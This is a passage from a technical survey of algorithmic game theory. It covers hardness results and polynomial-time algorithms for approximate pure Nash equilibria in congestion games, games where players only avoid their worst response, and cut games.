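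The power $f_j(x) = (mx+j)^d$ can also replace the exponential. It is a polynomial in $x$ with non-negative coefficients, and it is steep enough if the degree $d$ is at least $5m\ln(1+\rho)$. For $\rho = 2$, the required degree is 22 with four clauses and 5,494 with 1,000 clauses. In all these versions, one more user can multiply a latency by a factor that grows with the size of the formula, so no fixed bound on the jumps holds for all the games.

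Caragiannis and colleagues had already proved hardness for polynomials of growing degree by reworking Skopalik and Vöcking's original construction so that no resource has more than two users. The gates were the hard part, because a NAND gate outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1, and the original gate relied on a resource that becomes expensive with its third user. In the new gate, the player has two strategies for output 1, one that becomes expensive if the first input is 1 and another that becomes expensive if the second is 1. Output 0 is then the best choice only when both inputs are 1, and each resource connects just two players.

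With at most two users, only the latencies $f(1) = a$ and $f(2) = b$ matter, and a straight line can pass through any two values:

$$f(x) = (b-a)\,x + (2a-b).$$

The constant term of a linear latency is negative whenever the second user more than doubles the latency, which is how Caragiannis and colleagues obtained their hardness result for linear latencies with negative constant terms. If the coefficients must be non-negative, a polynomial of degree $d$ can grow by a factor of at most $2^d$ from one user to two, so a ratio of a million needs degree 20. To avoid latencies of 0, the construction replaces each with 1 and scales up the others. Its ratios have more digits the larger the circuit is, so the degree has to grow with the game. This result appeared in an appendix, and Scheder and Tantow note that later papers, including one by Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi, still raised the question it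 answers.

For symmetric games that mix costs and rewards, Magniez and colleagues proved hardness by building steep jumps out of resources whose own latencies change only gently. Suppose that a latency in a hard game rises by $\Delta$ when the $k$-th user arrives, and that the bound on jumps is 2. A pair of resources that players always use together can reproduce this rise:

| Users | Cost on the first resource | Cost on the second resource | Total |
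|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than $k$ | $\tfrac{2}{3}\Delta$ | $-\tfrac{2}{3}\Delta$ | 0 |
| $k$ or more | $\tfrac{4}{3}\Delta$ | $-\tfrac{1}{3}\Delta$ | $\Delta$ |

Neither resource's latency changes sign or changes by more than a factor of 2, but their total rises from 0 to $\Delta$, however large $\Delta$ is. One such pair for each user after the first, together with a resource whose constant latency equals the first user's, reproduces the original latency function. Every player's cost in every state is the same as in the original game, so the approximate equilibria are too. In a variant, each latency keeps the same absolute value and at most switches from a reward to a cost. One resource has a constant cost of $\tfrac12\Delta$, and the other gives a reward of $\tfrac12\Delta$ that becomes a cost of $\tfrac12\Delta$, so the total is 0 and then $\Delta$.

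These proofs all rely on one extra user multiplying another player's total cost by a huge factor. None applies to linear latencies with non-negative coefficients, or to polynomials of any fixed degree. Caragiannis and colleagues gave an algorithm that reaches a constant factor in these games. For linear latencies the factor is $2+\epsilon$, which they thought was close to the best possible, and they did not believe that every factor $1+\epsilon$ was achievable. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi have since improved on $2+\epsilon$. In 2025, Scheder and Tantow knew of no hardness result for any factor above 1 in these games and suggested LocalLexMax-4-SAT as a possible starting point for one.

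If players can have unequal weights, however, approximate equilibria may not exist. Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2020) proved that, with polynomials of degree $d$, deciding whether such a game has a $\rho$-approximate equilibrium is NP-complete, where $\rho$ is of order $\sqrt{d}$ up to logarithmic factors.

### Asking only that nobody does their worst

Another way to weaken the requirement is to ignore the size of gains and look only at how a player's actions rank. It may be enough for each player to choose one of their two or three best actions. The weakest requirement of this kind is that no player chooses their *worst response*, an action that is strictly worse for them than every other, given what the others are doing. If two actions tie for last place, neither is a worst response.

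Neither avoiding the worst response nor having no large gain available implies the other. Suppose a player's three options cost 100, 99 and 1. A player who chooses the second avoids the worst response but could cut the cost by a factor of 99 by switching. If the options instead cost 100, 99.5 and 99, a player who chooses the first is playing the worst response but could save only about 1 percent.

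A player with two strategies avoids the worst response exactly when they choose a best one. In Scheder and Tantow's game, a resource costs 0 unless every player who can use it does. Every state of this game in which each player avoids their worst strategy *or* has no $\rho$-move is therefore an exact equilibrium, so even allowing both concessions at once does not weaken the requirement.

Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding the Worst*, proved that avoiding worst responses stays PLS-complete in potential games for every fixed number $m \geq 2$ of actions per player, even though a player who picks one of 100 actions at random has at most a 1 percent chance of picking the worst. The input gives a Boolean circuit for each player that computes the player's payoff from everyone's actions. It does not include the potential, but an algorithm can compute it by starting from a fixed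 state, changing the players' actions one at a time and adding up the movers' gains. A player whose action is a worst response gains by switching to any other, so local search can increase the potential as long as such a player exists.

The hardness proof starts from potential games with two actions per player, where avoiding the worst action is the same as best-responding and finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete. The hard part is adding actions without making the problem trivial. If players in the Max-Cut game could choose between two identical copies of each side, no action would ever be the single worst one, so every state would be an equilibrium in this weak sense. Exact equilibria would be as hard to find as before.

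Ahunbay and colleagues replace each original player with a group of new players who have $m$ actions each. A fixed rule converts the group's choices into one of the two original actions, and every member receives the payoff that the original player would have received. Whatever the group's choices, the rule must make at least one member *pivotal*, meaning that any switch by that member changes the group's action.

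If the original player could gain by switching, the pivotal member would get a strictly higher payoff from any alternative, so that member is playing a worst response. If the original player could not gain, no member of the group can gain either. The states in which nobody plays a worst response therefore correspond to the exact equilibria of the original game.

It is not obvious that such a rule exists. With three actions and a group of two, the rule colours each square of a $3 \times 3$ grid black or white, and every square needs a row or column in which the other two squares both have the opposite colour. Each row or column can contain at most one such square, and there are only six rows and columns for nine squares, so a group of two is too small. Larger groups give higher-dimensional grids, with more lines through each point.

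Ahunbay and colleagues show that random colouring works for large enough groups. They use the Lovász Local Lemma, which considers a collection of bad events. If each has probability at most $p$ and depends on at most $d$ of the others, and $e\,p\,(d+1) \leq 1$ with $e \approx 2.718$, then there is a positive chance that none of them happens. For three actions, their groups have 144 members. With a random rule, a given member is pivotal at a given point with probability $\tfrac14$, so the probability that nobody is pivotal there is $(3/4)^{144}$, or about $10^{-18}$. This event depends on only about 41,000 others, easily few enough for the lemma to apply.

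The rule would be a table with $3^{144}$ entries, a 69-digit number. Nobody could write that table down, but its size does not grow with the number of players, so the reduction still counts as polynomial. The theorem is about how the difficulty grows, and this construction would not yield a hard game that anyone could build. The construction also relies on arbitrary circuits for the payoffs, a broader format than a list of latencies, so it does not by itself cover congestion games in which players have three or more strategies.

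The theorem holds even if all players receive the same payoff in every state, so conflicts of interest are not the source of the difficulty. In general games, a state where every player avoids their worst choice may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete.

### When few other players matter

Avoiding the worst does become easy if players have many actions and few people affect each of them. In a *graphical game*, the players are the vertices of a graph, and a player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their neighbours. Suppose nobody has more than $\Delta$ neighbours and every player has $m$ actions, with

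$$m \geq e\,(\Delta^2 + 1).$$

Ahunbay and colleagues prove that a game has a state in which nobody plays their worst response if each player has enough actions relative to their number of neighbours, whether or not the game has a potential. With up to three neighbours, 28 actions are enough, and with up to ten, 275 are. For the proof, suppose each player has $m$ actions and at most $\Delta$ neighbours, and everyone chooses uniformly at random. Each player then has a probability of at most $1/m$ of playing their worst response, and this event is independent of the same events for all players more than two steps away in the graph. At most $\Delta^2$ other players are within two steps, so the Lovász Local Lemma shows that, when $m$ is large enough, there is a positive probability that nobody plays their worst response.

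An algorithmic version of the lemma, by Robin Moser and Gábor Tardos, turns this into a method that takes polynomial time on average. The method starts from random actions and, whenever a player is playing their worst response, redraws the actions of that player and their neighbours.

In the same class of games, deciding whether an exact pure equilibrium exists is still NP-complete for every fixed number of actions $m \geq 28$. With 27 or fewer actions, the condition allows at most two neighbours, so the graph consists of paths and cycles, and a step-by-step search along them solves the problem. The hard games with 28 actions are known hard games with at most three actions and three neighbours per player, with copies of the actions added. The result about avoiding the worst covers all games in the class, including those without copies.

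This result is compatible with the hardness theorem because the condition limits how many other players can affect a player's payoff. In the hard potential games, a payoff can depend on groups of $6m \cdot 2^m$ players, far more than the condition allows with $m$ actions.

### Letting some players do badly

The requirement can also apply to only some of the players. Let $\alpha$ now be the minimum share of players who must each play an action in the top $\beta$ fraction of their options. With four actions per player, $\beta = \tfrac14$ means a best response and $\beta = \tfrac34$ means any action except the worst. Ahunbay and colleagues showed that, in general games with a fixed number of actions, a randomised algorithm finds such a state in polynomial time if $\alpha \leq \beta$, and the problem is NP-hard if $\alpha > \beta$.

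The algorithm guesses an action at random for each of the $n$ players and uses the payoffs only to check the result. Each player has probability at least $\beta$ of getting an action in their best $\beta$ fraction, so the expected share of players who do is at least $\beta$. A single guess falls short of the target with probability at most $n/(n+1)$. After $n+1$ independent guesses, the probability that all of them fail is below $1/e$, and more guesses make it as small as desired.

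To show hardness, Ahunbay and colleagues built games in which random guessing is essentially the best one can do unless a logical puzzle has a solution. Players form groups of $m$, numbered from 1 to $m$. Each player's number is added to the sum of the group's actions, and their payoff is the remainder when this total is divided by $m$. In a group of four, the payoffs are always 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and each player could get any of these by changing their own action. So whatever the group does, exactly one member is playing their worst response and exactly one a best response.

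Each group also stands for one input of a Boolean circuit. If the players within each group all choose the same bit, and these bits make the circuit output 1, all players receive a large bonus and everyone is playing a best response. More than three quarters of the players can avoid their worst response at the same time only if some input makes the circuit output 1, and deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete.

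For 100 players with four actions each, guessing can thus find a state in which 75 players avoid their worst response, or one in which 25 play a best response. Requiring 76 or 26 instead makes the problem hard. With 100 actions each, guessing can find a state in which 99 players avoid their worst response, but it guarantees only one best response. As the number of actions grows, it becomes easier to have almost every player avoid their worst response, but harder to have players play a best response.

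Guessing works equally well in potential games, but deciding whether a suitable state exists is no longer NP-hard, because a pure equilibrium always exists and satisfies any such requirement. The PLS-completeness theorem applies only when every player must avoid their worst response. In the games built for its proof, a state far from any equilibrium may have just one dissatisfied player in each of a few groups of 144, so the proof does not show that satisfying 99 percent of the players is hard.

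## How can a constant-factor equilibrium be computed?

In 2011, Caragiannis and colleagues presented an algorithm that finds a constant-factor equilibrium in polynomial time for congestion games whose latencies are polynomials of a fixed degree $d$ with non-negative coefficients. The hardness proofs in the last section do not cover these latencies. The algorithm works even when the players have different strategy lists, and its factor is $2+\epsilon$ for linear latencies.

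The players move by best responses, and the algorithm chooses only where they start and who may move when. In the game with 30 groups, play took exponentially long because high-cost players kept moving after the low-cost players had settled, which undid the low-cost players' savings. The algorithm instead settles players in order from highest cost to lowest.

### Sorting the players into blocks

Players' costs change during play, so the algorithm sorts players by their *optimistic cost* $\ell_u$, the lowest cost player $u$ could have if nobody else played. No strategy ever costs $u$ less than this. A polynomial latency of degree $d$ satisfies $f(n) \leq n^d f(1)$, so the strategy that is cheapest for $u$ alone never costs more than $n^d \ell_u$, however many others play. Right after a best response, $u$'s cost is therefore between $\ell_u$ and $n^d \ell_u$. With the latency $w(x-1)$, the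 optimistic cost would be 0 and this estimate would be useless, which is consistent with the hardness of games with negative constant terms.

The algorithm has an accuracy parameter $\psi > 0$. The first block starts at the largest optimistic cost, $b_1 = \ell_{\max}$, and each later boundary is lower by a fixed factor, the *block width*:

$$b_{i+1} = \frac{b_i}{2^{d+1}\, n^{2\psi+d+1}}.$$

Block $i$ contains the players with $b_{i+1} < \ell_u \leq b_i$. Two thresholds determine which savings are worth a move:

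$$q = 1 + n^{-\psi}, \qquad p = \left(\frac{1}{\theta_d(q)} - n^{-\psi}\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $\theta_d(q)$ is an upper bound on the ratio of the potential of any $q$-approximate equilibrium to the minimum potential. For linear latencies, $\theta_1(q) = 2q/(2-q)$.

For linear latencies and $\psi = 1$, a game with ten players has $q = 1.1$, $p \approx 3.24$ and a block width of 40,000. With 1,000 players, $q = 1.001$ and $p \approx 2.008$. Suppose that three of the ten players have optimistic costs of 100,000,000, 100,000 and 100, and that the first is the largest in the game. Block 1 runs from 100,000,000 down to 2,500, and block 2 from 2,500 down to 0.0625. The third player is in block 2, and the first two are both in block 1, although one's optimistic cost is a thousand times the other's.

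The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Every player adopts the strategy that would be cheapest if they were alone.
2. In phase 1, players in block 1 may make $p$-moves and players in block 2 may make $q$-moves, always to a best response. Everyone else stays put. The phase ends when no such move is left.
3. In phase 2, players in block 2 may make $p$-moves and players in block 3 may make $q$-moves, and so on down the blocks.

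Each block after the first thus takes part in two consecutive phases. In the first, its players make almost any move that lowers their cost. In the second, they move only if doing so lowers their cost by a factor of more than $p$, and after that they never move again.

The double turn handles players whose optimistic costs are close but who fall in different blocks. In the ten-player example, a player with an optimistic cost of 2,501 is in block 1 and one with 2,499 is in block 2. If block 2 waited until block 1 had finished, its players could then make large moves and upset a block 1 player whose costs are no higher than theirs. Because block 2 also moves during phase 1, it makes most of its moves while block 1 can still respond.

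### How far from the minimum can an equilibrium's potential be?

The algorithm works because a nearly exact equilibrium of a game with linear latencies has a potential at most about twice the minimum. Let $S$ be a $q$-approximate equilibrium with $q < 2$ and let $S^*$ be a state of minimum potential. Write $x_e$ and $y_e$ for the numbers of players who use resource $e$ in $S$ and $S^*$, and let the latency of $e$ be $a_e x$. (A constant term only adds slack.)

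No player can gain more than a factor $q$ by switching alone to their strategy in $S^*$, where they would meet at most $x_e + 1$ users on each resource. Adding up this condition over all players gives

$$\sum_e a_e x_e^2 \;\leq\; q \sum_e a_e\, y_e (x_e+1).$$

The potential is $\Phi(S) = \tfrac12 \sum_e a_e (x_e^2 + x_e)$, so

$$2\Phi(S) \;\leq\; q \sum_e a_e\, (x_e y_e + y_e + x_e).$$

For non-negative whole numbers, $xy \leq \tfrac12 x^2 - \tfrac12 x + y^2$. Substituting this for each product turns the right-hand side into $q\,\Phi(S) + 2q\,\Phi(S^*)$, and rearranging gives

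$$\Phi(S) \leq \frac{2q}{2-q}\,\Phi(S^*).$$

For an exact equilibrium the factor is 2, and Caragiannis and colleagues report examples that attain it. A small game with four players and five resources comes close. The resources have latencies $8x$, $4x$, $2x$, $x$ and $x$, and player $k$ can use only resource $k$ or resource $k+1$. If each player uses the first of their two resources, their latencies are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the potential is 15. This is an equilibrium because no player gains by switching alone. Player 1, for example, would share the resource with latency $4x$ and still have a latency of 8. If all four switched together, their latencies would be 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the potential would be 8. The ratio is $15/8$, and longer chains of the same kind bring it arbitrarily close to 2.

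*Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2011) extends the algorithm to players of unequal weight. It also introduces the name *stretch* for this worst-case ratio, which later papers also use.

### Why little is left to do in a block's second turn

When phase $i$ begins, the players in block $i$ have just finished making $q$-moves, so none has a $q$-move left. If nobody in block $i+1$ moves during phase $i$, then nobody in block $i$ moves either.

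To see why, let $A$ be the set of block $i$ players who move. With all other players fixed, those in $A$ play a smaller congestion game, in which each resource's latency also counts the fixed players using it. Let $\Phi_A$ be this game's Rosenthal potential, and let $c(u)$ be player $u$'s cost right after their last move of the phase. That move divided $u$'s cost by more than $p$, so it lowered $\Phi_A$ by more than $(p-1)\,c(u)$.

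The potential at the end is at most the sum of these costs $c(u)$. Line the players up in the order of their last moves. When $u$ moved for the last time, everyone earlier in the line was already in their final place, so $u$ paid at least the latency that Rosenthal's sum assigns to $u$'s position in the line. Together these facts give

$$\Phi_A(\text{start}) - \Phi_A(\text{end}) \;>\; (p-1)\,\Phi_A(\text{end}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Phi_A(\text{start}) > p\,\Phi_A(\text{end}).$$

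But the starting state was a $q$-approximate equilibrium for the players in $A$, so its potential is at most $\theta_d(q)$ times that of any other state they can reach. Since $p$ is larger than $\theta_d(q)$, this is a contradiction.

In practice, players in block $i+1$ do move during phase $i$ and can disturb block $i$, but only on the scale of their own small costs. With linear latencies, a player in block $i+1$ can always return to their original strategy, which costs at most $n b_{i+1}$. All of them together can therefore account for at most $D = n^2 b_{i+1}$. Caragiannis and colleagues use this to prove that, at the start of every phase after the first, the potential among the players who are going to move is at most

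$$\frac{b_i}{2n^{\psi}} = 2n^{\psi} D.$$

Suppose it were higher. Let $A$ now be the movers from block $i$, and let $X$ be the value of $\Phi_A$ at the start of the phase. The movers from block $i+1$ are still on their original strategies at that point and contribute at most $D$, so $X$ is more than $n^{\psi} D$. Repeating the argument about last moves, with $D$ added for the players of block $i+1$, shows that the potential of all the movers at the end of the phase is at most $X/p + D$. Now put the players of block $i+1$ back on their original strategies, which raises the potential by at most another $D$. The players in $A$ then have a potential of at most

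$$\frac{X}{p} + 2D \;<\; \left(\frac1p + \frac{2}{n^{\psi}}\right) X,$$

while everyone else is exactly where they were at the start. If $1/p + 2n^{-\psi}$ is at most $1/\theta_1(q)$, this is again less than the bound on the potential allows.

This last step uses the margin twice, but the published formula for $p$ subtracts $n^{-\psi}$ only once. Subtracting $2n^{-\psi}$ repairs the proof. This correction raises $p$ from 3.24 to 4.78 for ten players and from 2.008 to 2.012 for 1,000 players, and $p$ still tends to 2 as the number of players grows.

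In the ten-player example, the players in block 2 could have a potential of up to 250,000 if they stayed on their original strategies. After their turn in phase 1, those who will move in phase 2 have a potential of at most 125.

### Short phases and undisturbed players

Any player who moves in phase $i$ has an optimistic cost above $b_{i+2}$, so each move lowers the potential by more than $(q-1)\,b_{i+2} = n^{-\psi} b_{i+2}$. This bounds the number of moves. With linear latencies, every phase after the first starts from a potential of at most $b_i/(2n^{\psi})$, and $b_i$ and $b_{i+2}$ are two block widths apart, so the phase has at most $8n^{4\psi+4}$ moves. Phase 1 has no preparatory phase and starts from a potential of up to $n^2 b_1$, so it has at most $16n^{5\psi+6}$ moves. The algorithm skips empty blocks, so players can move in at most $n$ phases.

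The same bound on the potential limits how much later moves affect players who have finished. During phase 2, the cost of a block 1 player $u$ can rise only on resources that some mover uses at the end of the phase. The latencies of those resources add up to at most the movers' potential, so in the ten-player example $u$'s cost rises by at most 125. The cost of an alternative strategy for $u$ can fall only on resources that a mover used at the start of the phase. Adding $u$ to such a resource at most doubles its latency, so the alternative's cost falls by at most 250. Both changes are small relative to the cost of any strategy of $u$, which is more than 2,500.

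In general, later phases change both sides of the comparison for a player in block $t$ by at most $n^{-\psi}(b_{t+1} + b_{t+2} + \dots)$. The boundaries fall so steeply that this sum is at most $2n^{-\psi} b_{t+1}$, while every alternative costs the player more than $b_{t+1}$. The player had no $p$-move at the end of phase $t$, so at the end of the algorithm they cannot reduce their cost by a factor of more than

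$$p\left(1 + \frac{4}{n^{\psi}}\right).$$

The following values are for linear latencies, with the repaired $p$:

| Players | $\psi$ | Block width | $p$ | Final factor | Most moves in phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 40,000 | 4.78 | 6.70 | $1.6 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 3 | $4 \times 10^{8}$ | 2.012 | 2.02 | $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ |
| 1,000 | 1 | $4 \times 10^{12}$ | 2.012 | 2.02 | $1.6 \times 10^{34}$ |

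These bounds are polynomial in $n$ but very large. For ten players, ten resources and latencies of up to a billion, the limit for arbitrary improvement moves was only $10^{11}$. However, the block algorithm's bound does not depend on the latencies, even if they have a hundred digits. It also does not depend on the number of resources or strategies, which affects only the time a player needs to compute a best response.

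### A short path that players may not find

Every step after the starting state is an ordinary selfish move, so a polynomially long sequence of best responses leads from that state to a constant-factor equilibrium. Caragiannis and colleagues note that nobody had known such short sequences exist.

Players left to themselves have little reason to follow the algorithm's order of moves. With 1,000 players, someone in block 1 must pass up a saving of 40 percent while players in block 2 act on savings of 0.2 percent, and players in block 3 must wait however much they could save. The game may also start from a different state than the algorithm does. The game with 30 groups shows how slow play from a bad start can be without symmetry, although its jumps are too large for linear latencies. The block algorithm avoids this problem by choosing its own starting state.

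### Higher degrees

For polynomials of degree $d$ the algorithm is the same, and only the bound $\theta_d(q)$ changes. The original estimate of this bound is based on the players' total cost. The potential of any state is at most its total cost, and at least $1/(d+1)$ of it because $1^d + 2^d + \dots + x^d \geq x^{d+1}/(d+1)$. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis had already shown that the total cost of a 2-approximate equilibrium is within a factor $d^{O(d)}$ of the lowest possible, so the ratio of potentials, and with it the approximation factor, is also $d^{O(d)}$. Feldotto, Gairing and Skopalik later bounded the ratio more precisely, which gives factors of about 6 for quadratic latencies and 20 for cubic ones.

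### Responding to modified latencies

The final factor is only slightly larger than the potential ratio of the equilibria that blocks reach by $q$-moves. To improve it, Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi had players respond to modified latencies $f'_e$ while making $q$-moves in their block's first turn, and to the true latencies $f_e$ only while making $p$-moves in its second turn. If equilibria under $f'$ have a lower true potential than equilibria under $f$, the threshold $p$ can be lower too.

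Suppose that $z$ players stay put on a resource, that $k$ of the other players use it in the modified equilibrium $S$, and that $m$ of them use it in a comparison state $S^*$. The modified latencies must satisfy, for all $z$, $k$ and $m$,

$$\lambda \sum_{j=z+1}^{z+m} f_e(j) \;-\; m f'_e(z+k+1) \;+\; k f'_e(z+k) \;\geq\; \sum_{j=z+1}^{z+k} f_e(j).$$

Summing this over all resources turns the two sums into $\lambda\,\Phi(S^*)$ and $\Phi(S)$. The terms $k f'_e(z+k)$ add up to the players' total latency in $S$ under the modified latencies $f'$. The terms $m f'_e(z+k+1)$ add up to at least the sum of the latencies the players would have if each switched alone to their strategy in $S^*$. In an equilibrium under $f'$, the first total is no larger than the second, so $\Phi(S) \leq \lambda\,\Phi(S^*)$.

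Finding the $f'$ with the smallest $\lambda$ is a linear program with polynomially many variables and constraints. For the latency $f(x) = x$, a few cases of the inequality nearly settle it by hand. They give $f'(1) \leq \lambda$, then $f'(2) \leq 2\lambda - 1$, $f'(3) \leq 5\lambda - 5$ and $f'(4) \leq 9\lambda - 10.5$. Another case requires $f'(4) \geq 4$, so $\lambda$ is at least $29/18 \approx 1.611$. This agrees with the factor of 1.61 that Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi obtain from the full program. At that value, the cases leave no freedom in the first four modified latencies:

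| Users | True latency | Modified latency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

The modification raises the perceived latency of a resource for a lone user, so a second user now increases it by 38 percent instead of 100 percent. In the chain of four players, player 1's perceived latency would be $8 \times 1.61 \approx 12.9$ on the first resource and $4 \times 2.22 \approx 8.9$ when sharing the second. The state with potential 15 is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the state with potential 8 is.

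Players in the two active blocks now respond to different latencies, so Rosenthal's potential for the true latencies might not fall with every move. But the inequality implies that $f_e \leq f'_e \leq \lambda f_e$, and $p$ is slightly larger than $\lambda$, so any move that reduces a player's true cost by a factor of more than $p$ also lowers their modified cost. The potential built from $f'$ therefore falls with every move of either kind, and the phases remain short.

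The method also works for other non-decreasing latencies, in time polynomial in $\lambda$ and in the largest ratio $f_e(n)/f_e(1)$. This ratio is exponentially large in Scheder and Tantow's hard games, so the two results are compatible.

I know of no later algorithm that lowers the factor of 1.61 for linear latencies in general.

Ren, Wu and colleagues (2022) show in *ρ/(1−ε)-approximate pure Nash equilibria algorithms for weighted congestion games and their runtimes* that best responses alone can reach approximation factors below $(d+1)/(1-\epsilon)$, but the running time is polynomial only when the degree and two other constants of the game are fixed.

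### What stands in the way of $1+\epsilon$

The block algorithm works only if $p$ exceeds the potential ratio, so achieving a factor of $1+\epsilon$ would require finding states whose potential is within about $1+\epsilon$ of the minimum, which is NP-hard. Bilò and colleagues determined the best factor within which a polynomial-time algorithm can minimise Rosenthal's potential, assuming P ≠ NP. For linear latencies, this factor is 1.5.

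They obtain it by replacing each latency $f(x)$ with the average of $f(1), \dots, f(x)$. The total cost of the new game equals the potential of the old one, so Paccagnan and Gairing's algorithm for minimising total cost and their matching hardness result both carry over. The number 1.5 is the average of $x(x+1)/2$ when the number of users $x$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. With exactly one user, the value is 1.

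| Degree | Block algorithm, true latencies | Block algorithm, modified latencies | Best polynomial-time factor for the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.61 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.35 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 20 | 8.60 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 111 | 27.46 | 19.54 |
| 5 | 571 | 98.14 | 65.92 |

All these factors are up to an arbitrarily small $\epsilon$.

Unless NP = coNP, better modified latencies could not get below the last column either, even if players had unlimited time to reach equilibrium. If some easily computed $f'$ guaranteed a ratio of 1.4 for linear latencies, finding an equilibrium under $f'$ would be NP-hard. That problem is in PLS, and an NP-hard problem in PLS would imply NP = coNP. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* uses the same argument to show that perfect equilibria cannot guarantee a total cost below the corresponding hardness threshold.

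It is also unclear whether the block algorithm could get down to 1.5. The algorithm needs the ratio to hold for every subset of the players while the others keep their strategies fixed, because it isn't known in advance which players will move in the next phase. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi know of no other approximation algorithm with this property, and they expect that significant further improvements may need new ideas.

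This barrier applies to the method and does not show that $(1+\epsilon)$-approximate equilibria are hard to find, since an equilibrium need not have a low potential. The chain of four players, for example, has an exact equilibrium with nearly twice the minimum potential. In symmetric games with linear latencies, Chien and Sinclair's dynamics reach a $(1+\epsilon)$-approximate equilibrium, but its potential need not be close to the minimum.

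For asymmetric games with linear latencies, the problem is known to be PLS-complete only when the equilibrium must be exact or $\epsilon$ may be exponentially small. The second case is as hard as the first because, when all costs are whole numbers of at most $C$ and $\epsilon < 1/C$, a player who could save anything could save more than a factor of $1+\epsilon$, so every $(1+\epsilon)$-approximate equilibrium is exact. For constant factors between 1 and 1.61, no efficient algorithm or hardness proof is known. Nine years after Caragiannis and colleagues suggested that 2 was close to the best possible factor, essentially the same algorithm as theirs reached 1.61.

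The existing hardness proofs, including that of Scheder and Tantow, need much steeper latencies and are not easy to adapt. Proving hardness for a factor of 1.1 with linear latencies would require building a computation out of players who ignore any latency reduction below 9 percent, on resources where a second user can at most double the latency.

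## Which factors are reachable in cut games and with unequal players?

Factors close to 1 are just as poorly understood in *cut games*, where every player has only two strategies. Each vertex of a weighted graph is a player who chooses a side, left or right, and earns the total weight of the cut edges at their vertex. This is the Max-Cut game with earnings in place of costs. If a player's cut edges weigh $k$ and the uncut ones weigh $u$, changing sides exchanges the two. A $\rho$-move now multiplies the mover's earnings by more than $\rho$, so a player has no $\rho$-move exactly when

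$$u \leq \rho k.$$

A player whose cost is $u$, as in the Max-Cut game with latency $w(x-1)$, has no $\rho$-move under the same condition, so the two versions have the same approximate equilibria. In the triangle used earlier, the cut that isolates $c$ still has a factor of 3, because $a$ earns 1 and could earn 3 by switching sides.

In a *party affiliation game*, two players joined by a friendly edge both earn its payoff when they choose the same side. Players joined by any other edge earn its payoff when they choose different sides, as in a cut game. If all edges are friendly, every player earns the maximum payoff when everyone chooses the same side. Cut games are the opposite extreme, with no friendly edges, and algorithms for them also work for party affiliation games with few changes.

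### A factor of 3 from layers

If no vertex has more than $d$ edges, a $(d-1)$-approximate equilibrium is easy to find. A maximum spanning forest, the heaviest set of edges without a cycle, contains a heaviest edge at every vertex, and we can choose sides so that all the forest's edges are cut. Each player then earns at least the weight of their heaviest edge. Switching sides would earn them at most the weight of their other $d-1$ edges, which is at most $d-1$ times as much.

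The first constant factor, $3+\epsilon$, came from Bhalgat, Chakraborty and Khanna (2010), in *Approximating Pure Nash Equilibrium in Cut, Party Affiliation, and Satisfiability Games*. Write $W_v$ for the total weight of the edges at vertex $v$, which is the most that player can earn, and $W_{\min}$ for the smallest of these totals. With $n$ players, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Sort the vertices into layers, where layer $i$ runs from $W_{\min}(3n)^i$ up to $W_{\min}(3n)^{i+1}$.
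2. While some vertex has more than half of its weight in edges to lower layers, move it down by one layer.
3. Go through the layers from the top. In each layer, let the players make $(1+\epsilon/2)$-moves, counting only their edges to the same layer and higher ones, until no such move is left. Then fix their sides for good.

The third step is fast only if the players in a layer have similar weights, and they might not if step 2 moved a heavy vertex down many times. Bhalgat and colleagues showed that no vertex moves down more than once. Consider the total weight of the edges that cross the boundary between layer $i$ and the layers below it. This total is at most $n W_{\min}(3n)^i$ at the start, because every vertex below the boundary weighs less than $W_{\min}(3n)^i$. It never rises, because when a vertex drops out of layer $i$, more than half of its weight stops crossing the boundary and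 less than half starts to. A vertex that has dropped from layer $i+1$ to layer $i$ weighs at least $3n$ times $W_{\min}(3n)^i$, so its edges to lower layers make up at most a third of its weight, which is too little for it to drop again.

Every player counts at least half of their weight in step 3 and earns nearly half of what they count, so they earn about a quarter of their total weight. Later players cannot reduce these earnings, because the algorithm has already fixed both ends of the edges that produce them. Switching sides would earn a player at most the other three quarters, which gives the factor 3. By the same argument, every player in a $\rho$-approximate equilibrium earns at least $1/(\rho+1)$ of their own weight, so total earnings are at least $1/(\rho+1)$ of the maximum.

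In step 3, players ignore edges to lower layers, so some moves lower the mover's true earnings. Ordinary selfish play, by contrast, can be very slow. Bhalgat and colleagues built cut games that act as binary counters, with four players for each of $N$ digits and two more who never change sides. If $\epsilon < 1/(2N)$, there is a starting state from which every sequence of $(1+\epsilon)$-moves passes through $2^{N-1}$ separate checkpoints. Cut games therefore can't have a bound on the number of such moves that is polynomial in the number of players and $1/\epsilon$, like Chien and Sinclair's for symmetric games.

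But the proviso limits the result. One player in each digit must react to every higher digit separately, so a single higher digit can control only about a $1/N$ share of that player's weight. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ the construction stops at 49 digits, with 198 players and at least $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ moves. The construction therefore doesn't settle whether play with a fixed 1 percent threshold becomes exponentially long as games grow.

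### Short sequences of selfish moves

In *Short sequences of improvement moves lead to approximate equilibria* (2014), Caragiannis, Fanelli and Gravin reached the same factor for cut games using only selfish moves. They adapted the block algorithm for congestion games, sorting players by their maximum possible utility. Unlike the congestion algorithm, which has to choose its own starting state, theirs can start from any state and reaches a $(3+\epsilon)$-approximate equilibrium in on the order of $n^3/\epsilon^4$ moves, provided someone coordinates who moves when.

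The factor is again the largest amount by which a group of players could raise the potential, here the weight of the cut, by leaving an equilibrium together. Take an exact equilibrium in which some players may be frozen, and let a group $D$ switch sides. Let $c_1$ and $u_1$ be the weights of the cut and uncut edges with exactly one end in $D$, and let $c_2$ and $u_2$ be those with both ends in $D$. No member gains by switching alone, and adding up their conditions gives

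$$u_1 + 2u_2 \leq c_1 + 2c_2.$$

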